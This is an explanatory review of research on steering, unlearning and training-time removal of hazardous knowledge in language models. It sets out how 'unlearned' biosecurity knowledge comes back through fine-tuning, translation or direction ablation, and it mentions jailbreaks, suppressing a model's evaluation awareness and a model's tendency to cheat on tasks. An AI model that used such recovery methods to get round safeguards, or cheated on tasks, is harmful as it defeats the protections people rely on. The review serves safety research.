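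By 2026, some steering methods had caught up with prompting on certain tasks. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) presents a method that imitates what a prompt does to a model's internal states. It outperformed prompting on AxBench at one layer in each Gemma model, mainly because its answers included the requested concept more successfully. Its answers from the smaller model were noticeably less relevant to the question. In separate tests in the same paper, models followed instructions better with prompting and steering together than with prompting alone, although some wrote less coherently.

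The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* beat every other steering method in all 12 of the paper's comparisons. On AxBench, it scored 48 to 70 percent higher than the next-best steering method. Prompting did better still on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion. This suggests that a developer who wants a model to discuss a particular topic should probably start with a prompt, because writing one is easier than tuning a steering vector. Steering makes more sense for traits that are hard to produce by instruction.

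AxBench also only partly shows which method is better in general. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that the benchmark's concepts come from sparse autoencoder features, which are often very narrow. A method might be good at making a model mention bridges and bad at making it cautious, or the reverse.

### Uneven effects and side effects

An average score can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose steering makes a polite reply 30 percentage points more likely on six prompts and 20 points less likely on four others. The average is a 10-point gain, even though steering backfired on four of the ten. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which steering had a strong effect on some prompts, little effect on others, and the opposite of the intended effect on some. Vectors also often worked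 poorly when researchers reworded the prompts slightly. A company might accept such unreliability when steering for politeness, but a safety measure that makes some harmful answers more likely is much harder to defend.

Stronger steering does more damage to general ability. In one set of experiments that the same work describes, moderate steering reduced MMLU scores by only a couple of percentage points, while strong steering made the text noticeably worse. In AxBench, every increase in strength made the responses less relevant to the instruction, whichever steering method Wu and colleagues used.

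Steering may have other side effects that these tests miss. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for unintended changes only in fluency and instruction following. A steered model could therefore score well on AxBench even if it had become worse at recalling facts or refusing dangerous requests. Other benchmarks test some of these abilities, but few test them together or on the same steering methods.

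### Steering in deployed models

In June 2026, Anthropic described a safeguard that may have involved steering a model in public use. The original version of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 said that, for requests about developing frontier language models, the safeguard would make Fable less effective through methods "such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, and said that users would not be able to see it. The passage does not specify which of the three methods Anthropic used.

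Many researchers objected, mainly to the secrecy. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academics could no longer test the model properly. Their concern applies to any hidden steering of a hosted model, because users can't inspect its internal states. Anthropic changed the policy within two days. Fable now routes such requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user.

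Anthropic also used steering in its tests before release, suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated to help check how far the tests could be trusted. Side effects matter less in such tests than in a product, but they can still complicate the results. Steering the model against awareness of being graded also changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

Developers have made more progress in reading a model's internal states than in changing them. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed systems that use probes as a first check for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A probe needs far less compute than a separate language model that reads every conversation and, unlike a badly chosen steering vector, it can't make the answers worse.

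## Removing harmful knowledge from a trained model

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and screening its conversations with probes both leave the dangerous knowledge in its weights. A user who gets past the refusal can still reach that knowledge, and if the weights are public, later training can undo the refusal. Researchers working on unlearning therefore try to remove the knowledge itself.

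### Refusal, suppression and removal

If a model doesn't give a harmful answer, it may be refusing, it may be unable to express what it knows, or it may no longer have the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a harmless question to explain what removal means: was the World Health Organization founded in 1948 or 1949? (The answer is 1948.)

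| State of the model | What happens when someone asks for the year | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer, but could | It declines across many wordings, including attempts to get around the refusal |
| Suppression | The model gives a wrong or meaningless answer, but its weights still hold the right one | It fails in many formats, even when it tries to answer |
| Removal | The model can only guess | Nobody can recover the year, even by changing the weights, without supplying it |

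Deeb and Roger define removal formally as:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights after training, U is the unlearning method, Y is the right answer, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody could tell from the resulting weights whether the model was trained in our world or in an otherwise identical one where the organization was founded in 1949. If the two years were equally likely and the weights always revealed the right one, the mutual information would be 1 bit. The definition only suits facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

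Researchers can't retrain a large model many times under different conditions, so they test whether harmful knowledge has been removed by trying to recover it. If they succeed, the knowledge was still there, but a failure might only mean that the test was too weak.

In TOFU, a test that Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train a model on facts about invented authors, make it unlearn the facts about some of them, and compare it with a model that was never trained on those facts. This is stricter than checking for wrong answers. A model never trained on an author would still write a sensible sentence, so one that responds with gibberish fails. But the test compares only the models' outputs, so a model could pass while its weights still held the facts.

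### Detoxification by editing

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, applied the locate-then-edit approach to harmful answers. ROME and MEMIT need a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and a harmful request may not have a clear one. The team's method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), compares whole answers instead:

1. Take one harmful request, with a safe answer and an unsafe one, and record the model's internal states for both answers.
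2. Find the layer where the two states are furthest apart, which the researchers call the toxic layer.
3. Train only the second matrix of that layer's MLP, the "toxic region", for a few steps.

The training minimizes:

Loss = −c log P(safe answer | request) + KL(edited model, original model)

The first term falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The second measures how much the edited model's predictions on an ordinary question differ from the original model's, and c sets the balance between the two terms. DINM also ends every request with a sentence telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable.

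To test this, the researchers built SafeEdit, a benchmark with 540 harmful questions in nine categories and 48 prompts designed to get around safety training. A classifier judges whether each response is safe. The table shows the average percentage of safe responses over five tests, most of which use questions or attack prompts that were not part of the edit. (The averages for the unedited models are calculated from the five published scores.)

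| Version | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Added sentence, no edit | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Edit, no added sentence | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Added sentence and edit to a random layer | 80.3 | 67.9 |
| Full DINM | 88.6 | 96.6 |

A single example therefore had a large effect, although the added sentence could produce about half of the improvement without any edit. The choice of layer also mattered, especially in Mistral, where editing a random layer did worse than not editing at all. This doesn't show that toxicity is stored in the chosen layer. Differences between two residual streams can build up from layer to layer, so DINM's measure may favour late layers whatever the subject. Comparing DINM's choice with a fixed late layer would help settle this.

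The edit also lowered Mistral's score on trivia questions from 51.2 to 47.5 percent, and edited models sometimes refused to answer harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court.

Wang and colleagues compared DINM with training on safe answers and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer over another. They argue that these two methods bypass the toxic region, while DINM partly erases it. A toxicity probe gave nearly the same reading for the region's weights before and after ordinary safety training, but the information flowing into the region had changed. DINM left that flow unchanged and reduced the measured toxicity by 2.72 percent.

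This evidence for erasure is weak. DINM changes only the region's own weights, so it can't change the information flowing into the region for a given input. A reduction of 2.72 percent also seems too small to count as erasure, and the researchers call their explanation hypothetical. The safe answers used for editing begin with an apology and a refusal, so SafeEdit mostly measures whether a model has learned to refuse.

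Other editing methods have a similar problem when used for unlearning. Holmov and colleagues concluded that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. Even after edits to the fact-lookup layers, a model could still relearn some of what it was supposed to have forgotten about which sports athletes play.

### The WMDP test

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and a method for unlearning it. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote questions about topics close to the dangerous ones and left out the most sensitive material. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent.

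Li and colleagues checked whether the public questions are a reasonable substitute for more dangerous ones by also testing a model on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive. The model's accuracy on the two sets was similar, both before and after unlearning.

They argue that a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one that scores high isn't necessarily dangerous. It may have memorized facts without being able to combine them into a plan, and multiple-choice questions don't show whether it would give someone useful help. The claim about low scores is weaker, because a model can also score low when its knowledge is suppressed but still there.

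The scoring method also affects the result. Li and colleagues count whichever of the four answer letters the model rates highest as its answer, even if the model would write nonsense. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested the same unlearned version of Zephyr 7B but also recorded how accurate it was when it gave an answer. Li and colleagues report 31.2 percent on the biosecurity questions, and Doshi and Stickland report 14.6 percent. The lower score is more likely to mean that the model often fails to answer than that it has forgotten more, because a model that knew nothing about biology would get about 25 percent by guessing.

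Researchers still use accuracy on WMDP to measure the unlearning of hazardous knowledge, as in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), which proposes combining erasure with refusal.

### RMU

The method that Li and colleagues developed is called RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). It disrupts a model's internal states when the model reads hazardous text and tries to leave them alone otherwise. The researchers first choose a layer and a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout training. They then minimize two losses:

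Forget loss = average of ‖h′(t) − cu‖² over the tokens of hazardous text

Retain loss = average of ‖h′(t) − h(t)‖² over the tokens of ordinary text

Total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

Here h(t) is the original model's internal state at token t, and h′(t) is the corresponding state in the model being trained. The number c sets how far the states on hazardous text should move, and α sets how strongly the method preserves the states on ordinary text.

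Suppose a state has two entries, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 5, so the target is (3, 4). If the state on a hazardous token is (1, 2), the forget loss is 2² + 2² = 8. Moving the state to (3, 3) reduces the loss to 1. If the same training shifts the state on an ordinary token by 0.1, the retain loss is 0.01. But α was 1,200 for Zephyr, so this shift adds 12 to the total loss, more than the 7 removed from the forget loss, and the model therefore has to learn to distinguish hazardous text from ordinary text.

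An earlier version of RMU pushed states in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge. Li and colleagues then found that the direction made no difference, and that the method worked by making the states very large, which later layers seem unable to process. RMU makes limited use of knowledge mechanisms. Li and colleagues trained only MLP weights because they believe these encode knowledge, but they chose the layer by trying different ones, without tracing any facts.

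| Model | Biosecurity questions (%) | Cybersecurity questions (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

Scores on hazardous topics fell close to chance, while the overall score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only slightly. Losses were larger in MMLU subjects close to the hazardous topics. Zephyr's score on virology, which medical students need to learn, fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, about what guessing would give. Its score on computer security fell from 65 to 45 percent.

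The Center for AI Safety's web page *The WMDP Benchmark* describes unlearning as removing hazardous knowledge from the model altogether. In the project's paper, Li and colleagues offer some evidence for this. Linear probes recovered little from the unlearned models' internal states, and an automated jailbreak that worked on the original Yi model produced gibberish from the unlearned one, though they tried it on only one prompt per subject. They also acknowledge that their unlearning method, RMU, changes just three layers and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Deeb and Roger add that a linear probe isn't powerful enough to detect everything in the weights.

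### Relearning

Researchers can test whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model by training the model further and seeing whether its old answers return. The training text must not contain those answers, because the model could learn them again from it. After using RMU to unlearn cybersecurity knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the model on the same texts they had used for unlearning, and its performance recovered. This shows that RMU doesn't prevent relearning, but not whether the knowledge had remained in the model.

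Doshi and Stickland used general web text. They tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU trains a model away from the unwanted text and is meant to keep its other predictions the same. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions.

| Model and method | Original model (%) | After unlearning (%) | After training on web text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 66.2 |
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 65.7 |
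| Llama 3 8B, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 72.0 |

The models recovered almost everything they had appeared to lose. General web text may include some biology, but brief training on it could hardly teach a model the answers to so many specialist questions. Doshi and Stickland conclude that the unlearning methods teach the model to filter its answers but leave the knowledge in place.

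They also asked the questions in other ways, such as in translation, and report accuracy increases of up to 1,750 percent. Such percentages are misleading when the starting score is so low. In one case, translating the biosecurity questions raised Llama's accuracy after LLMU from 3.0 to 37.4 percent. Of the original questions the model answered, it got 59.4 percent right, so it answered only about 5 percent of them. It answered about 77 percent of the translated questions and got 48.6 percent of those right. Most of the increase came from the model answering more often, which is good evidence that LLMU had suppressed answers the model still knew.

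Deeb and Roger ran a more controlled test using facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of the facts, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on 157 others. As in Guo and colleagues' test on athletes, any of the 157 facts that the model recovers were probably never removed from its weights.

They measure the result as:

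Recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from ordinary training, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method tested, as long as unlearning did little damage to other knowledge. This rate can overstate how much knowledge survived, because the formula doesn't correct for guessing. If the original model scored 70 percent, a rate of 88 percent would mean a score of about 62 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the model would have kept about 81 percent of its advantage over chance.

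Deeb and Roger also tested invented birthdays that they had taught the model in a separate round of training. Their results suggest that unlearning looks more robust on facts taught this way than on facts from the original training. A method that makes a model forget TOFU's invented authors might therefore not work on knowledge from the original training.

### Why the knowledge comes back

Unlearning probably disturbs the path from the stored knowledge to the answer. RMU makes the internal states at one layer unusable but leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Later training does not reinforce this disturbance, so even small changes to the weights may gradually undo it.

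*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a project on LessWrong, gives more direct evidence. It tested versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had already applied unlearning methods. Suppressing a single direction in the RMU model's internal states raised its score on the biosecurity questions from 28.0 to 53.9 percent. The original model scored 73.2 percent, so this restored more than half of the loss. Suppressing random directions had no comparable effect. The intervention involved no further training and no new text, so the knowledge must already have been in the model.

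In another experiment, on a model trained with a variant of RMU, suppressing a different direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98 percent to zero but didn't improve the model's score on the biosecurity questions. This suggests that the model wasn't just refusing to answer them.

Multiple-choice scores can also exaggerate recovery. In a small sample of answers that became correct after the first of these interventions, only 40 to 47 percent came with reasoning that supported them. The unlearned models also reasoned poorly about many questions they had answered correctly throughout, so the unlearning itself causes some of the poor reasoning.

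### Tamper-resistant training

Some researchers try to make unlearning survive later training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe three approaches:

- TAR simulates attempts to retrain the model while unlearning is still under way, and adjusts the weights so that these attempts fail.
- ILU adds an objective meant to keep the effect of unlearning the same when the model goes through other training.
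- Sharpness-aware methods look for weights at which small changes do not bring the knowledge back.

The LessWrong project included models trained with ILU. The table shows their biosecurity scores after training on GSM8K, an unrelated set of school mathematics problems. NPO is another method that trains a model away from unwanted text. The last column gives the share of the accuracy lost in unlearning that the model regained.

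| Unlearning method | Before mathematics training (%) | After (%) | Lost accuracy regained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 92 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 61 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 48 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 37 |

ILU seems to help, but both models that used it still regained a substantial part of their old scores. The comparison is also rough because different groups produced the two RMU models and both NPO models wrote incoherent text. The NPO models' higher scores may therefore not reflect usable knowledge.

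The number of training steps a model needs to relearn harmful knowledge doesn't show whether that knowledge was removed. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method can make a model harder to train without removing any information. Even complete removal wouldn't stop someone with suitable data from teaching the model the material again. Li and colleagues therefore designed RMU for models that stay on a company's servers, where the developer can repeat the unlearning after any further training and before anyone uses the model.

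By 2026, no method had solved the problem of removing harmful knowledge from models with public weights. Jin and colleagues found that after the unlearning method RMU was applied to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's biosecurity score from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original 83.2 percent. They argue that tamper-resistant methods share RMU's basic weakness, because the suppressed knowledge is still in the released weights.

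## Training a model so that harmful knowledge can be cut out

When developers try to make a trained model unlearn harmful knowledge, that knowledge shares weights with everything else the model has learned. Developers who control the training can instead choose in advance which part of the model will learn the harmful material. They can then remove that material by deleting the part, without having to search for it.

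### Data filtering

A simpler option is to leave harmful documents out of the training text. A model that was never trained on a subject has little knowledge of it to recover, so researchers use models trained this way as a standard for judging other methods.

The difficulty is finding the harmful documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents. Only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and removing everything it flagged meant losing more than 8 percent of the training data. A less sensitive classifier would keep more harmless text but miss more harmful text.

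Filtering also gives every user the same model. A developer who wanted to offer virology knowledge to vaccine researchers but not to the public would have to train two models, and another for each further combination of subjects.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed keeping the harmful text in the training data but controlling which weights it changes. For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how to change that weight so that the model predicts the text better. Gradient routing multiplies these gradients by a mask that depends on the text. In the simplest case, each weight changes by:

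Change = −η × m × g

Here g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. The mask m is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 otherwise. Suppose a text about viruses gives a general weight a gradient of 0.3 and a weight assigned to virology a gradient of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary training would change them by −0.03 and −0.05. If the mask blocks virus texts from general weights, the general weight stays the same and the virology weight still changes by −0.05.

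In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters on web text. Wherever the next word was "California", they restricted the training signal in layers 6 to 18 to one entry of the residual stream. After training, "California" was the word most closely aligned with that entry. "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not restricted the training signal for those words.

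They call this effect absorption. If unlabelled related text also changes the assigned weights, deleting those weights can remove knowledge that a filter would have missed. This is their answer to the objection that anyone who can label harmful text well enough to route it could filter it out instead.

The researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons to some layers, routed selected words from these stories to the new neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. They then repaired the damage from the deletion with a few steps of further training on the other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, the method worked better than every alternative they tried, including filtering.

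### Selective gradient masking

The original method blocks the training signal partway through the network. Shilov and colleagues point out that this disturbs the training of other weights, and that harmful text can still change some of the general weights. Their version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), calculates all the gradients as usual and then sets some of them to zero just before updating the weights.

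The developer first assigns a small part of every transformer block to the harmful subject. What happens next depends on the text:

| Training text | Forward pass (the model predicts the text) | Backward pass (training calculates the changes) | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | The whole model runs | Gradients for the general weights become zero | Assigned weights only |
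| Labelled harmless | The assigned weights are zero | Normal | General weights only |
| Unlabelled | The whole model runs | Normal | All weights |

The second row prepares the model for the deletion by training it to predict some harmless text without the assigned weights. After training, the developer permanently sets those weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia. They used biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text, as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. In each block, they assigned biology one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They treated a random tenth of the other articles as harmless and the rest as unlabelled.

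The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they converted each loss into a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means an ordinary model could have reached the same performance with 38 percent less computing.

| Method | Penalty on related subjects (%) | Penalty on general topics (%) | Biology text needed to relearn (million tokens) |
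|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 38 | 5 or 6 | 92 |
| Weak filter | 7 | −10 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 67 | −15 | 92 |
| RMU | – | – | 13 |

Shilov and colleagues report both 5 and 6 percent for SGTM's penalty on general topics. The filters have negative penalties on these topics because their models were trained on more text about them in place of the removed biology text.

For the last column, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model did. Even a filtered model can learn biology from this text, so a method passes if its model takes about as long to retrain as the filtered one. SGTM passes, but models treated with RMU, which disrupts a trained model's internal states on harmful text, relearn biology much faster.

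SGTM's apparent lead over the weak filter may only reflect its slightly worse general performance. Shilov and colleagues stopped training a weakly filtered model early so that it and the SGTM model predicted general text equally well. The two models then took about the same time to relearn. The SGTM model's biology performance also recovered faster at first, and the researchers suggest that SGTM removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

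### Text that the labels miss

The main argument for SGTM is that real labels contain mistakes. A model trained on filtered data learns from every harmful document that the filter misses, whereas SGTM should direct much of that learning to weights that the developer will delete. If the labels were perfect and the developer wanted a single model without the harmful knowledge, there would be little reason to prefer SGTM, because filtering is simpler, harms general performance less and removes the knowledge about as well.

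Shilov and colleagues tested this with stories in English and Spanish. They tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model while deliberately leaving some of the Spanish text unlabelled. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did, but it left the model's English slightly worse. With 1 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model's English was about as good as the filtered model's had been four-fifths of the way through training. In wider tests that also included English text wrongly labelled as Spanish, filtering matched SGTM only when the labels caught all the Spanish.

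The researchers measured how much of the unlabelled text still reached the general weights:

Leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training)

In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.007. Leakage is 1 by definition for filtering. It fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled.

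This trend is encouraging, because filtering may need to become more accurate as models grow and learn more from each document. But 64 million parameters is tiny, and the leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to Spanish words, which makes it appear to retain less Spanish than it does. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results but not when measuring leakage. English and Spanish also have few words in common, so they are probably easier to separate than dangerous and harmless biology.

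The evidence for how absorption works is mixed. Without any masks, Spanish text produced much larger gradients in the assigned weights than English text, as absorption would predict. But the general weights received gradients of similar size from both languages. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes, which they did not measure, matters as well as their size.

### Separate modules for separate subjects

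A developer may want to give different users access to different dangerous subjects. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds a small MLP module to every layer for each subject and trains it only on that subject's text and some general text, which keeps the model stable whichever modules are on. The developer can then switch each module on or off for a given user.

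Unlike SGTM, GRAM deliberately lets some labelled text change the general weights. In the main experiment, half of the batches on each dangerous subject did so. This makes the model better when the module is on, but makes removal less complete when it is off.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Roland and colleagues scored each model by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in training. A score of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as the ordinary model does after 60 percent of its training. A filtered model still scores above zero, because general knowledge of English and science helps it predict these texts.

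With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering and needed one training run instead of five. When the researchers removed half the labels, the average score on subjects that should have been absent was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. This supports the claim that routing works better than filtering when labels are missing, and the subjects tested were more realistic than Spanish.

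A simpler method, which trains a model on filtered text and then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each dangerous subject, did as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. GRAM did better when labels were missing. It could also run several modules together, while combining adapters generally made the model worse.

Roland and colleagues also retrained the models on the missing subjects. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, and much better than a conventional unlearning method. But they used only about half a million tokens for each subject, far fewer than the 92 million in the Wikipedia experiment, and they expect that a larger attempt would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

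### Mixture-of-experts models

SGTM and GRAM require training a model from the beginning. Jin and colleagues tried to get a similar result with models that already exist, using the structure of a mixture-of-experts model. The output of a mixture-of-experts layer is:

y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

Here x is the token's vector, each E is one of the k experts the router chooses for this token, and each g is the weight the router gives that expert. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the router chooses 8 of 256 experts in each layer. Every token also passes through a shared expert and the attention heads.

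Developers can delete an expert without redesigning the model, so they could remove harmful knowledge this way if it were confined to particular experts. Ordinary training doesn't reliably give each expert its own subject, but DEMix, an earlier design, assigns experts to subjects from the start. Roland and colleagues found that DEMix did poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, because every expert had to learn basic language for itself.

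Jin and colleagues call their method REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts). It works as follows:

1. Expansion. The researchers count how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In each layer, they copy the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates. They also scale down the originals, by half in the main biology experiment, to weaken the knowledge there.
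2. Masking. Hazardous text can change only the added experts and the router, and general text can change only the original experts and the router. The model also has to process general text without the added experts. Attention and the shared experts stay fixed.
3. Routing losses. Two extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the added experts and general text elsewhere.
4. Excision. The researchers delete the added experts.
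5. Cleanup. They apply RMU to the experts that remain, to suppress hazardous knowledge that the deletion missed.

The first routing penalty depends on z, the average share of the routing weight that goes to the added experts. For the main biology experiment it is:

Hazardous text: 6 × max(0, 0.75 − z)

General text: max(0, z − 0.02)

If the added experts receive 60 percent of the weight on hazardous text, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9, and it falls to zero once their share reaches 75 percent. But an added expert could receive very little weight and still be among the eight that process a general token. The second penalty therefore applies to general text whenever the highest score among the added experts comes too close to the eighth-highest score among the original ones.

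"Relocating" is slightly misleading for the biology experiment on Qwen3.5. The added experts had a learning rate of zero in that run, so they kept what they had copied from the original experts. The changes came from weakening and retraining the originals and redirecting the hazardous text.

These are the results on Qwen3.5 for WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, and for MMLU:

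| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| After steps 1 to 3 | 81.8 | 80.4 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Deleted, then cleaned up | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| Cleaned up, with the added experts put back | 80.8 | 80.1 |

Jin and colleagues' main result comes from comparing the last two rows. Deleting the added experts lowers the hazardous score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by only 2.9. However, the MMLU score is then 5.2 points lower than the original model's.

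They conclude from the same two rows that the added experts store the hazardous knowledge. Yet before the cleanup, deleting these experts lowered the score by 18.9 points, and the model still answered 62.9 percent of the questions correctly. The cleanup disrupts only three early layers. Putting the added experts back lets hazardous text bypass that disruption, which may explain some of the recovery, and much of the knowledge may still be in the rest of the model.

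The choice of experts did matter. Another model, Intern-S2, scored 79.4 percent before any deletion. Deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9 percent on average, while deleting the added experts reduced it to 64.3 percent.

### Fine-tuning after the experts are gone

Jin and colleagues then trained the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. They also compared REX with nine other unlearning methods. Among those that didn't ruin the model's general abilities, RMU had the lowest score on Qwen3.5 before the training on ordinary instructions. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores.

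| Method | Qwen3.5 (%) | Intern-S2 (%) | Gemma 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, before → after fine-tuning | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 |
| REX, fine-tuned with the added experts in place, which the developer then deletes | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 |
| REX, fine-tuned after the deletion | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 |
| REX with no cleanup or fine-tuning | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |

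Jin and colleagues emphasize the results in the second row, which apply to a developer who still has the added experts, fine-tunes the full model and deletes the experts just before release. Jin and colleagues think the router sends related text to the added experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them also removes whatever the model relearned.

Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the third row is a better guide to what happens after release. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning brought the score back to within 0.3 points of its value before the cleanup. This suggests that ordinary training undid nearly all of the cleanup but not the effects of the earlier steps. REX still outperformed RMU here by 5 to 17 points.

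None of these tests involved fine-tuning on hazardous text. Jin and colleagues also removed life-science material from the instructions, so the results cover only accidental recovery of the removed knowledge. An attacker would fine-tune on text about the missing subject, and REX could do much worse against that. SGTM and GRAM have been tested this way, though on small models.

### Knowledge with more than one use

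Even with perfect labels, developers would still have to decide what to do with knowledge that is both useful and dangerous. Deleting the biology experts from Qwen3.5 and cleaning up the model reduced its average on ten biology and health subjects in MMLU from 86.9 to 66.9 percent, a drop that a medical student would notice. Its average on other subjects fell by less than three points. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM also substantially damaged the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, although less than the strict filter did.

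Giving trusted users the full model would avoid some of this harm if the full model were good at the subject, but with SGTM's standard settings it is not. The Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85 percent on biology even before the deletion, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. With looser masks and more assigned neurons, the penalty was 30 percent before the deletion and 88 percent afterwards, compared with about 95 percent for filtering. The developer therefore has to choose between a more capable full model and a more thorough removal. REX does better here, since the full Qwen3.5 model kept most of its hazardous knowledge.

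Training can also make subjects easier to separate. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* compares six versions of the Wikipedia model, trained with SGTM for between none and all of the training steps. Each version then underwent three ordinary unlearning methods, without deletion of the assigned weights. For the same amount of forgetting, the models whose internal states separated biology most clearly lost about a quarter as much other knowledge under two of the methods, including RMU. The benefit was much smaller under the third. SGTM may have changed other properties of the models too, but the result suggests that developers could use routing to reduce the damage that later unlearning does to other knowledge.

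### Scale and replication

The Wikipedia model was too small for tests such as WMDP to be informative, so Shilov and colleagues measured only how well it predicted text. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on models with up to 5 billion parameters and found that its results stayed close to those of filtering. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they don't know how instruction tuning would affect the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used routing on models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, but it aimed to remove a tendency to cheat on tasks, not to remove knowledge.

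Jin and colleagues tested REX on three large, recent models using the WMDP benchmark. Each result comes from a single random seed, though, and the work dates from October 2026, so other teams have had little time to check it.

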